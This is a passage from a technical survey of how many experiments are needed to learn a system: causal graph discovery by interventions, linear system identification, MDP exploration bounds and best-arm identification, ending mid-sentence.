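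Suppose $X$ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and $X$ causes $Y$, which equals $0.6X$ plus independent normal noise with variance 0.64. Then $Y$ also has variance 1, and the correlation is 0.6. If instead $Y$ has the standard normal distribution and causes $X$, which equals $0.6Y$ plus independent normal noise with variance 0.64, the joint distribution is the same. The KL divergence between the two systems is therefore zero, and no amount of passive data gives evidence about whether $X$ causes $Y$ or $Y$ causes $X$.

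If the experimenter sets $X$ to 2, the average of $Y$ is 1.2 if $X$ causes $Y$ and 0 if $Y$ causes $X$. When $X$ is the cause, each sample gives 0.76 units of evidence, and the bound for two close hypotheses falls from infinity to 3.5 samples at $\delta=0.05$. Passive data can reveal the direction only with further assumptions. In linear systems, it is enough to assume either that the noise isn't Gaussian or that it has the same variance in every variable (Xu and Zhang, 2026, *FOCUS*).

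With three or more variables, passive data can orient some arrows. Suppose $A$ and $C$ are each linked to $B$ but not to each other. If both arrows point into $B$, then $A$ and $C$ are independent, but they become dependent when the experimenter looks only at cases with a particular value of $B$. In the other three ways to draw the arrows, $A$ and $C$ are dependent but become independent once $B$ is known. Observation alone can't tell these three graphs apart because they imply the same independence relations. Such a set of graphs is called a Markov equivalence class.

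*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of $2^{m^2}$ systems that all produce the same passive data. With $m=10$, a learner that only observes can do no better than guess among $2^{100}$ possibilities. Ten interventions are enough to identify the system. The counting bound rules out fewer, because each intervention in this family has at most $2^{10}$ possible outcomes. Choosing each intervention based on earlier results doesn't reduce the number needed.

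### Randomizing one variable or many

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) counts the experiments needed when nothing is known about the graph. If an experiment randomizes $X$ but not $Y$, and the two remain dependent whatever other variables the analysis adjusts for, then $X$ affects $Y$ directly. If some adjustment makes them independent, either $Y$ affects $X$ or there is no direct link. Distinguishing these two cases requires another experiment that randomizes $Y$ but not $X$, or neither of them. An experiment that randomizes both gives no information about the link between them.

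If each experiment can randomize only one variable, $N-1$ experiments are enough for $N>2$ variables, and in the worst case no adaptive strategy can succeed with fewer. The worst case occurs when every pair of variables is directly linked and each variable the experimenter randomizes happens to be one that all the untested variables affect. The experimenter then learns nothing about the order of the untested variables, so as long as two remain, the arrow between them can point either way.

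If each experiment can randomize any number of variables, $\log_2 N$ rounded down, plus 1, is enough and in the worst case necessary. The construction uses a binary code, like the group tests that located a needle in a haystack. With eight variables, numbered from 0 to 7, each of the first three experiments randomizes those with a 1 in one binary digit:

| Experiment | Variables randomized |
|---|---|
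| 1 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 4 | None |

Any two variables' numbers differ in at least one binary digit, so some experiment randomizes exactly one of the two. The fourth experiment is necessary because the first three all randomize variable 7, whose code is 111, so they can't distinguish an arrow into it from no link. With only seven variables, the experimenter can leave out the code 111, and three experiments are enough. For 1,000 variables, the method takes 10 experiments, compared with 999 if each can randomize only one variable.

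Eight variables allow about 784 billion graphs, so identifying one takes almost 40 bits. Four experiments can supply them because each yields a whole distribution rather than a single yes or no. The experiments don't depend on each other's outcomes, so the experimenter can run all four in parallel. Hu, Li and Vetta later showed that choosing the groups at random lowers the expected number of experiments to order $\log\log N$, even for the hardest graph.

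When an experiment can randomize at most $k$ variables, with $k$ below $N/2$, Eberhardt and colleagues give the number as

$$\left(\frac{N}{k}-1\right)+\frac{N}{2k}\log_2 k,$$

which is 19 for 64 variables and $k=8$. They describe this as necessary in the worst case, but 14 experiments are enough here. The experimenter can arrange the variables in an 8-by-8 grid and randomize seven of the rows and seven of the columns, one at a time. Any two variables are in different rows or different columns, so some experiment randomizes exactly one of them, and several others randomize neither.

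### Confirming a graph and finding it

Passive data are often easy to collect, so later work mostly assumes that the experimenter already knows the equivalence class and only has to orient the remaining arrows. The directions of some arrows follow from those of others. If $A$ affects $B$, $B$ is linked to $C$, and $A$ and $C$ have no link, then the arrow between $B$ and $C$ must run from $B$ to $C$, because passive data would have revealed two arrows meeting at $B$.

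*Verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (Choo, Shiragur and Bhattacharyya, 2022) compares finding the true causal graph with confirming it when someone already suspects it. The verification number is the fewest single-variable interventions that would confirm the true graph. Any method of finding the graph needs at least that many, because it also has to rule out every alternative.

The number of interventions needed depends on the graph's covered arrows. An arrow from $u$ to $v$ is covered if $u$ and $v$ have the same direct causes, apart from $u$ itself. Reversing a covered arrow gives another graph in the same equivalence class, so neither passive data nor the directions of the other arrows can determine its direction. The experimenter therefore has to randomize one end of every covered arrow. Choo and colleagues prove that this is enough to determine the remaining directions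 too.

In a path, each variable is linked only to its neighbours in a line. If no two arrows meet, one variable is the source and all the arrows point away from it. Only the arrows that leave the source are covered, so randomizing the source confirms the graph. An experimenter who doesn't know the source can randomize the middle variable. If one neighbour doesn't respond, the source is on that side, and the search continues there. With 100 variables, this takes at most 6 interventions. An experimenter who must choose all the single-variable interventions in advance needs 50, enough to include at least one end of every link. The same bisection works on any tree, a graph whose links form no loops.

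If all eight variables are directly linked to each other, the covered arrows are the seven between consecutive variables in the causal order. Confirming the graph takes 4 interventions, for example on the second, fourth, sixth and eighth variables. Finding the order can take 7. An experimenter who picks at random among the variables with links of still unknown direction needs 5 on average.

| Eight variables, known equivalence class | Confirm, one at a time | Find adaptively, one at a time | Fixed in advance, one at a time | Fixed in advance, many at once |
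|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Every pair linked | 4 | 7 | 7 | 3 |

The last column shows that adaptivity helps on a path mainly because each experiment can randomize only one variable. Without this limit, a single experiment that randomizes every second variable orients every arrow, however long the path is. Similarly, adaptivity in noisy search saved far more when only comparisons were allowed.

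For any graph, Choo and colleagues give an adaptive method that needs at most order $\log n$ times the verification number of interventions, where $n$ is the number of variables. At each step, the method finds a group of mutually linked variables whose removal splits the unresolved part of the graph into pieces of at most half the size, and randomizes the variables in the group one at a time. It resolves the whole graph after about $\log_2 n$ steps. Confirming the arrows among $w$ mutually linked variables takes at least $w/2$ interventions, rounded down, so each step uses at most one more than twice the verification number. The path shows that no method can avoid the logarithmic factor in general.

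The gap can be much larger if the experimenter only wants to know the direction of certain arrows. *Subset verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (2023) describes graphs in which one intervention would confirm the direction of all the chosen arrows, but in the worst case any search needs at least as many interventions as it would take to include one end of every chosen arrow.

### A limited number of rounds

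A laboratory may be able to run many interventions in parallel but have time for only a few rounds. Choo and Shiragur (2023), in *Adaptivity Complexity for Causal Graph Discovery*, prove that with $r$ rounds, where $r$ is at most $\log_2 n$, the number of interventions needed is at most on the order of $r\,n^{1/r}$ times the verification number. They also prove that some graphs require this many.

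The example is again a path of 100 variables. In the first round, the experimenter randomizes every tenth variable, each in its own experiment. If the source is variable 42, the results give the direction of every arrow except those between variables 41 and 49. A second round of four interventions, on every other variable in that stretch, gives the rest. Adding the second round provides most of the possible saving, since it cuts the total from 50 interventions to 14. Three rounds take 10, and full adaptivity takes 6.

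### Hidden causes, cancelling effects and imperfect interventions

All these counts assume that no unmeasured variable affects two of the measured ones. If there is such a hidden cause, randomizing $X$ still shows whether it affects $Y$, but a correlation between two variables that the experimenter leaves alone no longer proves a direct link. Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured that $N$ single-variable experiments, or $2\log_2 N$ experiments that randomize several variables at once, would always be enough even with hidden causes. For eight variables, that would be 8 and 6 experiments, compared with 7 and 4 without hidden causes.

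A lemma in *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) implies that single-variable experiments aren't always enough if the experimenter relies only on independence tests. Suppose $A$ affects $B$, $B$ affects $C$, and every pair also has a hidden common cause. The experimenter wants to know whether $A$ affects $C$ directly. Randomizing $A$ alone doesn't settle this, because $A$ affects $C$ through $B$ either way. Adjusting for $B$ doesn't help, because the hidden cause of $B$ and $C$ then makes $A$ and $C$ dependent even without a direct effect. Only randomizing both $A$ and $B$ in the same experiment gives the answer. If a variable has ten direct causes, the same problem can require randomizing all ten at once.

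Independence tests also generally can't detect a hidden cause of two variables when one affects the other. Murat Kocaoglu and his co-authors proposed detecting such a cause by comparing the results when the experimenter observes a value with the results when they set it. For example, if 70% of patients who choose a drug recover but 50% of those assigned to it do, and no measured variable explains the difference, something hidden affects both the choice and the recovery.

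Feedback loops can increase both the number of experiments needed and the number of variables that must be randomized at once. Let $\zeta$ be the size of the largest group of variables that all affect one another, directly or indirectly. Xu and Zhang cite a result that identifying the arrows takes at least $\zeta$ experiments, and some experiment must randomize at least $\zeta-1$ variables. For eight variables in one such group, that means at least 8 experiments, including one that randomizes at least 7 variables, while the binary code needs 4 experiments and never randomizes more than 4 variables at once. Xu and Zhang prove that both minimums can be higher if there are also hidden causes. Their method comes within logarithmic factors of their lower bounds, but it can't detect a hidden cause of two variables that directly affect each other.

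A second assumption, called faithfulness, is that variables are independent only when the graph requires it. It fails when effects cancel. Suppose $X$ raises $Y$ directly but also raises $Z$, which lowers $Y$ by the same amount. Then $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated, and passive data look as if $X$ and $Y$ both affected $Z$. A method that relies on the equivalence class would treat every arrow as settled and stop without intervening, even though it has the arrow between $Y$ and $Z$ backwards and misses the one from $X$ to $Y$. Randomizing $X$ while holding $Z$ fixed would reveal the mistake.

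Interventions may also be imperfect. A drug may lower blood pressure without fixing it at a chosen value, so its other causes still affect it. A correlation between blood pressure and another variable then doesn't show which affects which. The intervention counts don't cover this case. Choo and colleagues list imperfect interventions as a limitation of their results, along with the assumption of unlimited samples.

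### A limited number of samples

When samples are limited, the number of runs needed per intervention depends on how clear the outcomes are. *Causal Discovery in Action* (2026) studies chain reactions in which disabling one component always stops the components that depend on it. Any other component still activates in each run with probability at least $q$, so the experimenter makes a mistake only if one of these stays inactive in every run of that intervention. With $n$ runs per intervention, the chance of any mistake among $N$ components is at most $N(N-1)e^{-qn}$. For $q=0.2$ and a 5% failure probability, 36 runs per intervention are enough for eight components, and 85 are enough for 1,000.

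Detecting weak effects takes many more samples. In *FOCUS*, Xu and Zhang study linear systems with Gaussian noise, where the experimenter starts without any data and wants to learn both the graph and the strength of every arrow. Their lower bound on the expected number of samples has the same form as Chernoff's and grows like $\ln(1/\delta)$. Their adaptive method matches this growth up to a constant factor that depends on the system. They also prove that setting a variable to one end of its allowed range is always best, because larger changes have larger effects.

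The weakest arrows in their simulations have strength 0.15, and the experimenter can set variables to values between $-2$ and 2. If such an arrow runs from $X$ to $Y$, setting $X$ to 2 shifts $Y$ by 0.3. With a noise variance of 1 and $\delta=0.05$, distinguishing this arrow from no arrow takes at least 59 samples on average, even if everything else about the system is known. The simulations covered only five to seven variables. The adaptive method soon overtook one that picked interventions at random, and the estimated graph was often correct well before the estimates of the arrows' strengths settled.

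A small number of interventions can still require many statistical tests. *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables* (2026) proves that a method based on yes-or-no tests of the data needs at least $N(N-1)/2$ tests for $N$ variables, because each pair may or may not have an arrow. With 1,000 variables, ten experiments must therefore support at least 499,500 tests. If we limit the total chance of error to 5% by adding up the tests' error probabilities, each test can fail only about once in 10 million times. In simulations in *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (2026), most methods did worse with 1,000 samples per intervention than with 10,000.

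## Systems that carry a state from one experiment to the next

An experimenter who pools samples or randomizes a gene can start each experiment afresh, under whatever conditions the method requires. Many systems don't allow this. A furnace at 400 degrees can't reach 900 a second later, and a patient's response to today's dose depends on last week's doses. Such a system has a state, and each experiment starts from the state the last one left. The experimenter has to steer the system into the conditions they want to test, often before they know how it responds to their inputs.

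Control theorists call this problem system identification. They mostly study linear dynamical systems,

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t,$$

where $x_t$ is a list of $d$ numbers that describes the state at step $t$, $u_t$ is the input that the experimenter chooses, and $w_t$ is random noise. The matrices $A$ and $B$ say how the state and the input affect the next state, and the main task is to estimate $A$. Each step counts as one experiment, because it takes one unit of time and yields one observation of the state.

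If some component of the state stays near zero, its effect on the other components is too small to distinguish from the noise. The noise or the inputs must therefore keep the state moving, which control theorists call excitation. An input is persistently exciting if it keeps moving the state in every direction the experimenter needs to learn about.

### One variable

Take a single variable without inputs, $x_{t+1} = a x_t + w_t$, where the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and $a$ is between $-1$ and 1. The least-squares estimate of $a$ is the value that minimizes the sum of squared prediction errors. Its own error is

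$$\hat a - a = \frac{\sum_t x_t w_t}{\sum_t x_t^2}.$$

The noise at each step is independent of the current state, so this error has a variance of about $\sigma^2/\sum_t x_t^2$. In the long run, the variance $v$ of the state stays the same from one step to the next, which means that $v = a^2 v + \sigma^2$, or $v = \sigma^2/(1-a^2)$. After $T$ steps, the sum of squares is therefore about $T\sigma^2/(1-a^2)$, and the estimate has variance

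$$\frac{1-a^2}{T}.$$

The number of steps needed to estimate $a$ does not depend on the noise level, because stronger noise also moves the state more. A standard error of 0.01 takes about 7,500 steps at $a=0.5$ but only about 200 at $a=0.99$. Each observation gives more information about $a$ when $a$ is close to 1, because the effects of past noise build up and move the state further. At $a=0.99$, the state typically strays about seven times as far as the noise of a single step would take it.

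The figure of 200 applies to a system that is already fluctuating when the experiment begins. *Sample Complexity Lower Bounds for Linear System Identification* (Jedra and Proutiere, 2019) gives a formula for the expected sum of squares when the system starts at rest. The table shows the estimated number of steps needed to reach a standard error of 0.01, based on this formula.

| $a$ | Steps from rest | Typical size of the state by then, relative to the noise |
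|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 7,500 | 1.2 |
| 0.99 | 250 | 7 |
| 1 | 142 | 12 |
| 1.1 | 33 | 51 |

The last three rows are rough because the sum of squares varies a lot from run to run in those cases. An unstable system, with $a$ above 1, takes the fewest steps to identify. But its state grows exponentially, so a real machine might break before the experiment ended.

Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018) proved in *Learning Without Mixing* that the least-squares error falls like $\sqrt{(1-|a|)/T}$ when $|a|$ is clearly below 1, like $1/T$ when $|a|$ is very close to 1, and like $1/|a|^T$ when $|a|$ is above 1.

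Jedra and Proutiere's instance-dependent lower bound comes from the two-hypothesis argument. If a rival system has $a+2\epsilon$ in place of $a$, the two predict next states that differ by $2\epsilon x_t$, so a step provides on average $2\epsilon^2x_t^2/\sigma^2$ units of evidence. The expected sum of squares, divided by $\sigma^2$, must therefore reach at least

$$\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}.$$

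For $\epsilon=0.02$ and $\delta=0.05$, this takes about 2,000 steps at $a=0.5$ and 96 at $a=0.99$. Least squares needs about 7,200 at $a=0.5$, or 3.6 times the minimum. A second paper by Jedra and Proutiere, *Finite-time Identification of Stable Linear Systems* (2020), proved that least squares comes within a constant factor of such bounds for every stable system, including those with many variables.

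### Several variables

With several variables, noise may move the state a long way in some directions and hardly at all in others. The Gramian,

$$\Gamma_k = \sum_{s=0}^{k-1} A^s (A^s)^\top,$$

describes this. After $k$ steps from rest, the state has covariance $\sigma^2\Gamma_k$. The smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}(\Gamma_k)$, shows how much the noise moves the state in the direction where it moves least.

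Simchowitz and colleagues consider systems without inputs in which no component grows exponentially. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the least-squares estimate satisfies

$$\|\hat A - A\| \le \frac{C}{\sqrt{T\,\lambda_{\min}(\Gamma_k)}}\sqrt{d\ln\frac{d}{\delta}+\ln\det\left(\Gamma_T\Gamma_k^{-1}\right)},$$

where $C$ is a constant and the norm is the largest error in the predicted next state for a state of length 1. The block length $k$ can be any number for which $T/k$ is at least a constant times the expression under the second root. A longer block raises $\lambda_{\min}(\Gamma_k)$, but leaves fewer blocks.

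Slow systems are easy to learn, but the older way to deal with correlated data made them seem hard. It treated two observations as independent once they were far enough apart that the earlier state had little effect on the later one. In a system with $a=0.99$ that takes about 100 steps, so 100 steps counted as roughly one sample.

Simchowitz and colleagues instead cut the data into blocks of $k$ steps. Fresh noise moves the state during each block, wherever it started. At each step in the second half of the block, the state is at least a typical distance from zero in any given direction with probability at least 3/10. Over many blocks, the sum of squares is therefore almost certain to be large in every direction, and the proof does not need the effect of earlier states to fade. *Long-Context Linear System Identification* (2024) gives a similar result for systems whose next state depends on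 several past states.

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove a lower bound that holds for every method when the system rotates the state and shrinks it by a factor $\rho$ at each step. This bound matches their upper bound up to logarithmic factors unless $\rho$ is within about $d/T$ of 1.

*Near optimal finite time identification of arbitrary linear dynamical systems* (Sarkar, 2018) shows that least squares can fail when the state grows, even if the signal is much stronger than the noise. Suppose two unconnected components each grow by 10% per step. Early noise determines the ratio between them, and growth preserves that ratio, so the states line up in one direction. In the perpendicular direction, the state stays small and its position is correlated with later noise. Least squares therefore estimates the growth factor in the perpendicular direction as about 0.91 instead of 1.1, however long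 the experiment runs.

### Choosing the inputs

An experimenter who controls the inputs can excite the system more than noise does. Theorists limit the average power of these inputs, just as they limit the weights in a sparse measurement.

Suppose $a=0.99$, each unit of input moves the state by one unit, and the input is as strong as the noise. Starting from rest, a random input doubles the variance of the state and reduces the number of steps needed from 250 to about 150. A constant push reduces it to 34, because its effects add up while random pushes partly cancel. The constant push would eventually hold the state at $1/(1-a)=100$ times the noise level. Once the state has settled, a constant push contributes $(1+a)/(1-a)=199$ times as much to the sum of squares per step as a random input of the same power.

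The best input depends on $A$, which the experimenter doesn't know. The method by Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2020), in *Active Learning for Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems*, therefore alternates between estimation and design. It starts with random inputs and estimates $A$. It then computes the periodic input that would best excite the estimated system in its least excited direction, applies that input for an epoch three times as long, and estimates again. They assume that $B$ is known, and prove that for small $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ every method needs at least

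$$T \ge \frac{\sigma^2}{8\epsilon^2}\cdot\frac{\ln\frac{1}{2.4\delta}}{\max_u\lambda_{\min}\left(\sigma^2\Gamma_\infty+\gamma^2\Gamma^u_\infty\right)}$$

steps, where $\gamma^2$ is the permitted power and $\gamma^2\Gamma^u_\infty$ is what the input $u$ contributes to the average squares of the state. As $\delta$ approaches zero, their method comes within a constant factor of this bound. Random inputs can't always do so, even when the experimenter tunes how strong they are in each direction. For $d$ components that each have $a=1-1/d$, the best random input needs on the order of $d$ times as many steps.

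However, choosing inputs adaptively doesn't change the dependence on $\epsilon$. For any stable system, halving the error still takes four times as many steps. Adaptive choice reduces the number of steps by a factor that depends on the system, and the reduction can be very small.

*High Effort, Low Gain* (Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli, 2025) studies the case where the experimenter has a finite list of candidate systems. The benefit of designing inputs instead of choosing them at random depends on how the candidates differ. In one example, the only unknown is whether one component affects another with strength 0.1 or 0.2. If nine other inputs drive parts of the system that are already known, a random input wastes nine tenths of its power on them. When inputs are much stronger than the noise, the lower bound is about ten times as high for random inputs as for the best input. If the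 system has only the useful input, the bound is the same for random and designed inputs.

Their simulations show the same contrast. Designed inputs identified the true system much faster than random ones when there were three alternatives that differed from it in only a few entries. The advantage was much smaller with 20 alternatives drawn at random around the true system, because the uncertainty lay in all directions and random inputs covered them all. In both cases, the method did about as well acting on its current best guess as it did knowing the true system.

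More recent work covers other models and restrictions on the input. *Hidden Convexity in Active Learning* (2025) studies ARX systems, where the next output depends linearly on recent outputs and inputs. Random inputs are enough to identify these systems but usually don't minimize the number of steps needed. *Optimal Centered Active Excitation in Linear System Identification* (2026) gives lower bounds for active methods and an algorithm that designs the best random input with an average of zero.

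### Chains that are exponentially hard to learn

Even the best input may not reach the part of the system that the experimenter wants to learn about. Tsiamis and Pappas (2021), in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn*, consider a row of $n$ components, where each drives the one before it:

$$x_i(t+1) = \rho\,x_i(t)+\rho\,x_{i+1}(t), \qquad \rho<\tfrac12.$$

Noise enters the chain only at its two ends. The experimenter can measure how strongly component 2 affects component 1 only if component 2 moves, but any signal from the far end shrinks at each link. With $\rho=0.25$, even a constant push loses two thirds of its strength per link, so in a chain of 20, component 2 moves about 390 million times less than component 20.

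They prove that some systems of this kind require

$$N \ge \frac{4^{\,n-3}}{3\epsilon^2}\ln\frac1\delta$$

steps, whatever method the experimenter uses. At $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives 1.6 million steps for 10 components and 1.7 trillion for 20, although a chain of 20 has only 39 connections. Much stronger inputs would reduce the number of steps, but their energy would have to grow exponentially with the length of the chain.

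Letting inputs or noise enter the system at more points can greatly reduce the number of steps needed to identify it. The controllability index, $\kappa$, is the number of steps that inputs or noise need to reach every part of the system. Tsiamis and Pappas prove that the number of steps least squares needs grows at most exponentially with $\kappa$, as long as the system isn't too close to one that the inputs and noise can't fully reach. It is therefore at most polynomial in $n$ if $\kappa$ stays small. In their simulations of a similar chain, the number of steps seemed to grow exponentially when the input entered only at one end, or at that end and the middle, but polynomially when it entered at every second component.

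This bound applies to recovering $A$. If component 2 hardly ever moves, a wrong estimate of its effect barely changes the predictions under ordinary inputs, so an experimenter who only wants predictions needs far fewer steps. But *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (2022) shows that learning to control a linear system can also take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the dimension.

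### Nonlinear systems

Many results for linear systems carry over to nonlinear ones if the next state is a weighted sum of known functions of the current state and input, and only the weights are unknown. But in a nonlinear system, some functions may matter only in states that the experiment never reaches. For example, if a spring becomes stiffer only when it stretches beyond 10 centimetres, random pushes that never stretch it beyond 5 centimetres provide no information about the extra stiffness, no matter how many are applied.

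*Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (2026) studies when random inputs are enough to identify a system. This matters when the inputs also have to do useful work, so the experimenter can only add small random changes to them. The key condition is that the known functions are real-analytic, which means they equal their power series near every point. An analytic function that is zero throughout a small region is zero everywhere, so any function that affects the system has some effect even in a small region. Without this condition, random inputs may fail even if the functions are infinitely differentiable, and the experimenter may have to steer the system deliberately.

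In *Online design of experiments by active learning for nonlinear system identification*, Xie and Bemporad (2025) found that inputs chosen during the experiment gave accurate models of nonlinear benchmark systems from fewer samples than random inputs did.

### Markov decision processes

When the system has a finite number of states, researchers usually model it as a Markov decision process, or MDP. In each of $S$ states, the experimenter picks one of $A$ actions. The state and action determine the probability of each next state and a reward, here between 0 and 1. The episode ends after $H$ steps (the horizon), and the system returns to a starting state. Each episode counts as one experiment.

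A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The usual goal is to find a policy whose expected total reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, with probability at least $1-\delta$. In 2021, Domingues, Ménard, Kaufmann and Valko proved that if the transition probabilities may differ from step to step, the worst case takes at least on the order of

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac1\delta$$

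episodes. The hard systems hide one slightly better choice among many. In each episode, the experimenter waits as long as they like, goes to one of about $S$ states and takes one of $A$ actions. This leads to a good state, which pays 1 at every remaining step, or to a bad one, which pays nothing. The chance of reaching the good state is 1/2, except for one combination of time, state and action, where it is slightly higher.

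The good state yields a total reward of order $H$, so raising the chance of reaching it by about $\epsilon/H$ raises the expected reward by about $\epsilon$. By the two-hypothesis bound, detecting such an advantage takes order $H^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes. There are about $SAH$ combinations of state, action and step, and each episode tests only one, so the total is of order $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, it doesn't matter when the action is taken, and one factor of $H$ drops out. With 100 states, 10 actions, 10 steps and $\epsilon=1$ (a tenth of the largest possible reward), this is about 100,000 episodes for fixed probabilities and 1,000,000 for changing ones, ignoring constants and logarithms.

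In reward-free exploration, the experimenter explores before knowing which outcomes they will want, and must then be able to compute a good policy for any reward function. Jin, Krishnamurthy, Simchowitz and Yu proved in 2020 that this takes at least order $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes, or about 10 million in the example. They also gave a method whose episode count matches this bound in $S$, $A$ and $\epsilon$, up to logarithmic factors.

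The extra factor of $S$ appears because the experimenter has to learn more about each action. If the reward function is known, the experimenter needs only one number for each action, the average reward that follows it. Planning for every possible reward function requires the probabilities of all $S$ next states, and estimating these to a fixed total error takes a number of samples proportional to $S$. This is close to identifying the whole system, except that the experimenter can ignore states that no policy reaches often.

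### The combination lock

The worst-case bounds assume that the experimenter explores well. A combination lock with 10 actions and 10 steps shows why this matters. Only one action is right at each step, and a wrong action sends the experimenter back to the start. The only reward comes when the lock opens.

An experimenter who picks actions at random gets all ten right once in $10^{10}$ tries on average. If they can see how far they have got, they can repeat the actions they know to be right and then try a new one. Each failed try rules out one action at one step, so there are at most 9 failures per step. The lock therefore opens in at most 91 tries, and in 46 on average. The counting bound is 10 tries, because each try has 11 possible outcomes, but the experimenter could reach it only if they could split the remaining combinations more evenly.

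If the experimenter sees only whether the lock opened, each failed try rules out just one combination, as it did for the lock with two buttons. Finding the right combination then takes 5 billion tries on average and almost 10 billion at worst. The system and its possible actions are the same as before, so the difference comes entirely from observing the intermediate states.

Directed exploration needs a way to decide where to go when there is no reward to follow. One common approach is to add an exploration bonus to the reward, as *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) explains. A simple bonus is proportional to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of times the learner has taken a given action in a given state. In the lock, this bonus leads the learner back to the furthest position it has reached and then to an action it hasn't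 tried there.

Counting works badly when there are too many states to visit any of them twice. Some methods instead give a bonus for states where the learner's predictions were wrong. But if a wrong action leads to a screen of random numbers, the learner can never predict them, so the bonus never disappears and the learner may keep going back to the screen instead of opening the lock. Caron and colleagues analyse a bonus based on information gain, the expected drop in the entropy of the learner's beliefs about the system. Once the learner knows that the numbers are random, seeing more of them teaches it nothing about how the system works, so it gets no bonus for returning to the screen. They prove that the bonus falls to zero as the learner becomes certain of the dynamics and rewards. In their experiments, a method that plans ahead using this bonus did substantially better than the alternatives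 when rewards were rare.

### When a simple formula doesn't help

Real systems often have far too many states for a bound proportional to $S$ to be useful. If the system has some simple structure, the bound might depend on that instead. For example, suppose the experimenter knows $d$ features of each state and action, and the value of an action is a weighted sum of these features, where value means the total reward that follows if the experimenter acts optimally afterwards. Only the $d$ weights are unknown, but this does not guarantee that a number of episodes polynomial in $d$ is enough.

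Du, Kakade, Wang and Yang showed in 2020 that a linear formula with known features does not guarantee a short search if the formula is only approximately right. Consider a tree with two actions at each of 20 steps and a reward at just one of its roughly one million end points. High-dimensional spaces have room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, so about 5,500 features are enough to give each end point its own direction, with an overlap of at most 0.1 between any two. If the weights point in the direction of the rewarded end point, the formula gives 1 there and at most 0.1 everywhere else, so it is nearly correct. But it doesn't help find the reward, which can still take about a million tries. Each further step doubles the number of end points and requires only about 280 more features.

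Even if the formula is exact, some systems still require exponentially many experiments. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári proved this using systems with a very large number of actions, and their lower bound holds even if the experimenter can put the system into any state at will. In 2021, Wang, Wang and Kakade considered systems in which the formula is exact and the best action is better than every other action by a fixed margin. A polynomial number of experiments is then enough if the experimenter can choose any state, but some of these systems still require exponentially many if the experimenter has to reach each state by acting from the start.

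If both the values and the transition probabilities are linear in the features, a polynomial number of episodes is enough. Assuming only that the values are linear doesn't guarantee that what the experimenter learns in one state is useful in another.

### One measure for all these problems

Foster, Kakade, Qian and Rakhlin introduced the decision-estimation coefficient in 2021 as a single measure of difficulty for problems in which a learner acts and observes the results. Foster, Golowich and Han refined it in 2023. In the version for experimenters who only care about their final decision, there is a class $\mathcal M$ of possible systems and a reference model $\hat M$. The experimenter picks a mixture $q$ of policies to experiment with and a mixture $p$ to use at the end. The coefficient is the largest loss that they might still suffer in a system that their experiments could hardly distinguish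 from the reference:

$$\max_{\hat M}\,\min_{p,q}\,\max_{M\in\mathcal M}\Big\{\mathrm{loss}_M(p)\;:\;\mathbb E_{\pi\sim q}\,D^2\big(M(\pi),\hat M(\pi)\big)\le r^2\Big\}.$$

The loss is how far the final decision falls short of the best one for $M$. The squared Hellinger distance $D^2$ measures how different the outcomes of policy $\pi$ are under the two models. It plays the same role as the KL divergence but is bounded. The formula resembles Chernoff's design, which also picks a mixture of experiments against the alternative model that is hardest to distinguish, but here an alternative matters only if it would make the final decision bad.

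Ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the worst-case loss with $T$ experiments is at least the coefficient at $r^2 = 1/T$, and some method keeps it at or below the coefficient at $r^2 = \ln|\mathcal M|/T$.

In the version of the lock with a hidden state, suppose the reference model is a lock that never opens. For any two mixtures the experimenter picks, some combination has probability at most about $10^{-10}$ in both. A lock with that combination differs from the reference only when the experimenter tries it, so they can't rule it out until $r^2$ falls to order $10^{-10}$, which requires on the order of $10^{10}$ tries.

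Suppose the experimenter can see the state, and that in the reference model the first four actions are right but every choice for the fifth fails. The experimenter plays those four actions and then a random fifth. If the true lock starts with the same four, the fifth action has a 1-in-10 chance of succeeding, which is impossible in the reference model. If it doesn't, the experimenter sees an earlier failure on the first try. The same approach works for every reference model, so the coefficient drops to zero once $r^2$ is below a constant times 1/10. The lower bound is therefore of order 10 tries, and the upper bound is of order $10\ln 10^{10}$, or about 230. The simple strategy above needs between 1 and 91 tries.

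The factor $\ln|\mathcal M|$ between the two bounds is the main weakness of the coefficient. It arises because the lower bound leaves out the experiments needed to estimate which system in the class is the true one. For a large class, the bounds may be too far apart to be useful. In 2024, Chen, Foster and colleagues combined the approach with Fano's inequality to account for these experiments, and closed the gap up to polynomial factors for convex classes of systems. The individual locks don't form a convex class, because an average of two locks opens with probability 1/2 for either combination.

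## Finding the best option without identifying everything

An experimenter who only needs to find the best option can leave most of the system unidentified. For example, a company with 1,000 candidate drugs needs precise data on the best few, and just enough on the rest to know that they are worse. The extent to which this reduces the number of experiments depends on how many options are close to the best, and on whether testing one option gives information about the others.

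In the simplest model, each test of option $a$ returns its average payoff $\mu_a$ plus random noise, and tests of one option give no information about any other. The experimenter must name the option with the highest average payoff, with at most a probability $\delta$ of being wrong. Researchers call the options arms, after the levers of slot machines, and the task best-arm identification.

### Ruling out every other winner

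Take any rival system in which the options have averages $\lambda_a$ and a different option is best. A reliable method must give different answers on the two systems, so the argument for two close hypotheses applies. If $N_a$ is the number of tests of option $a$, then

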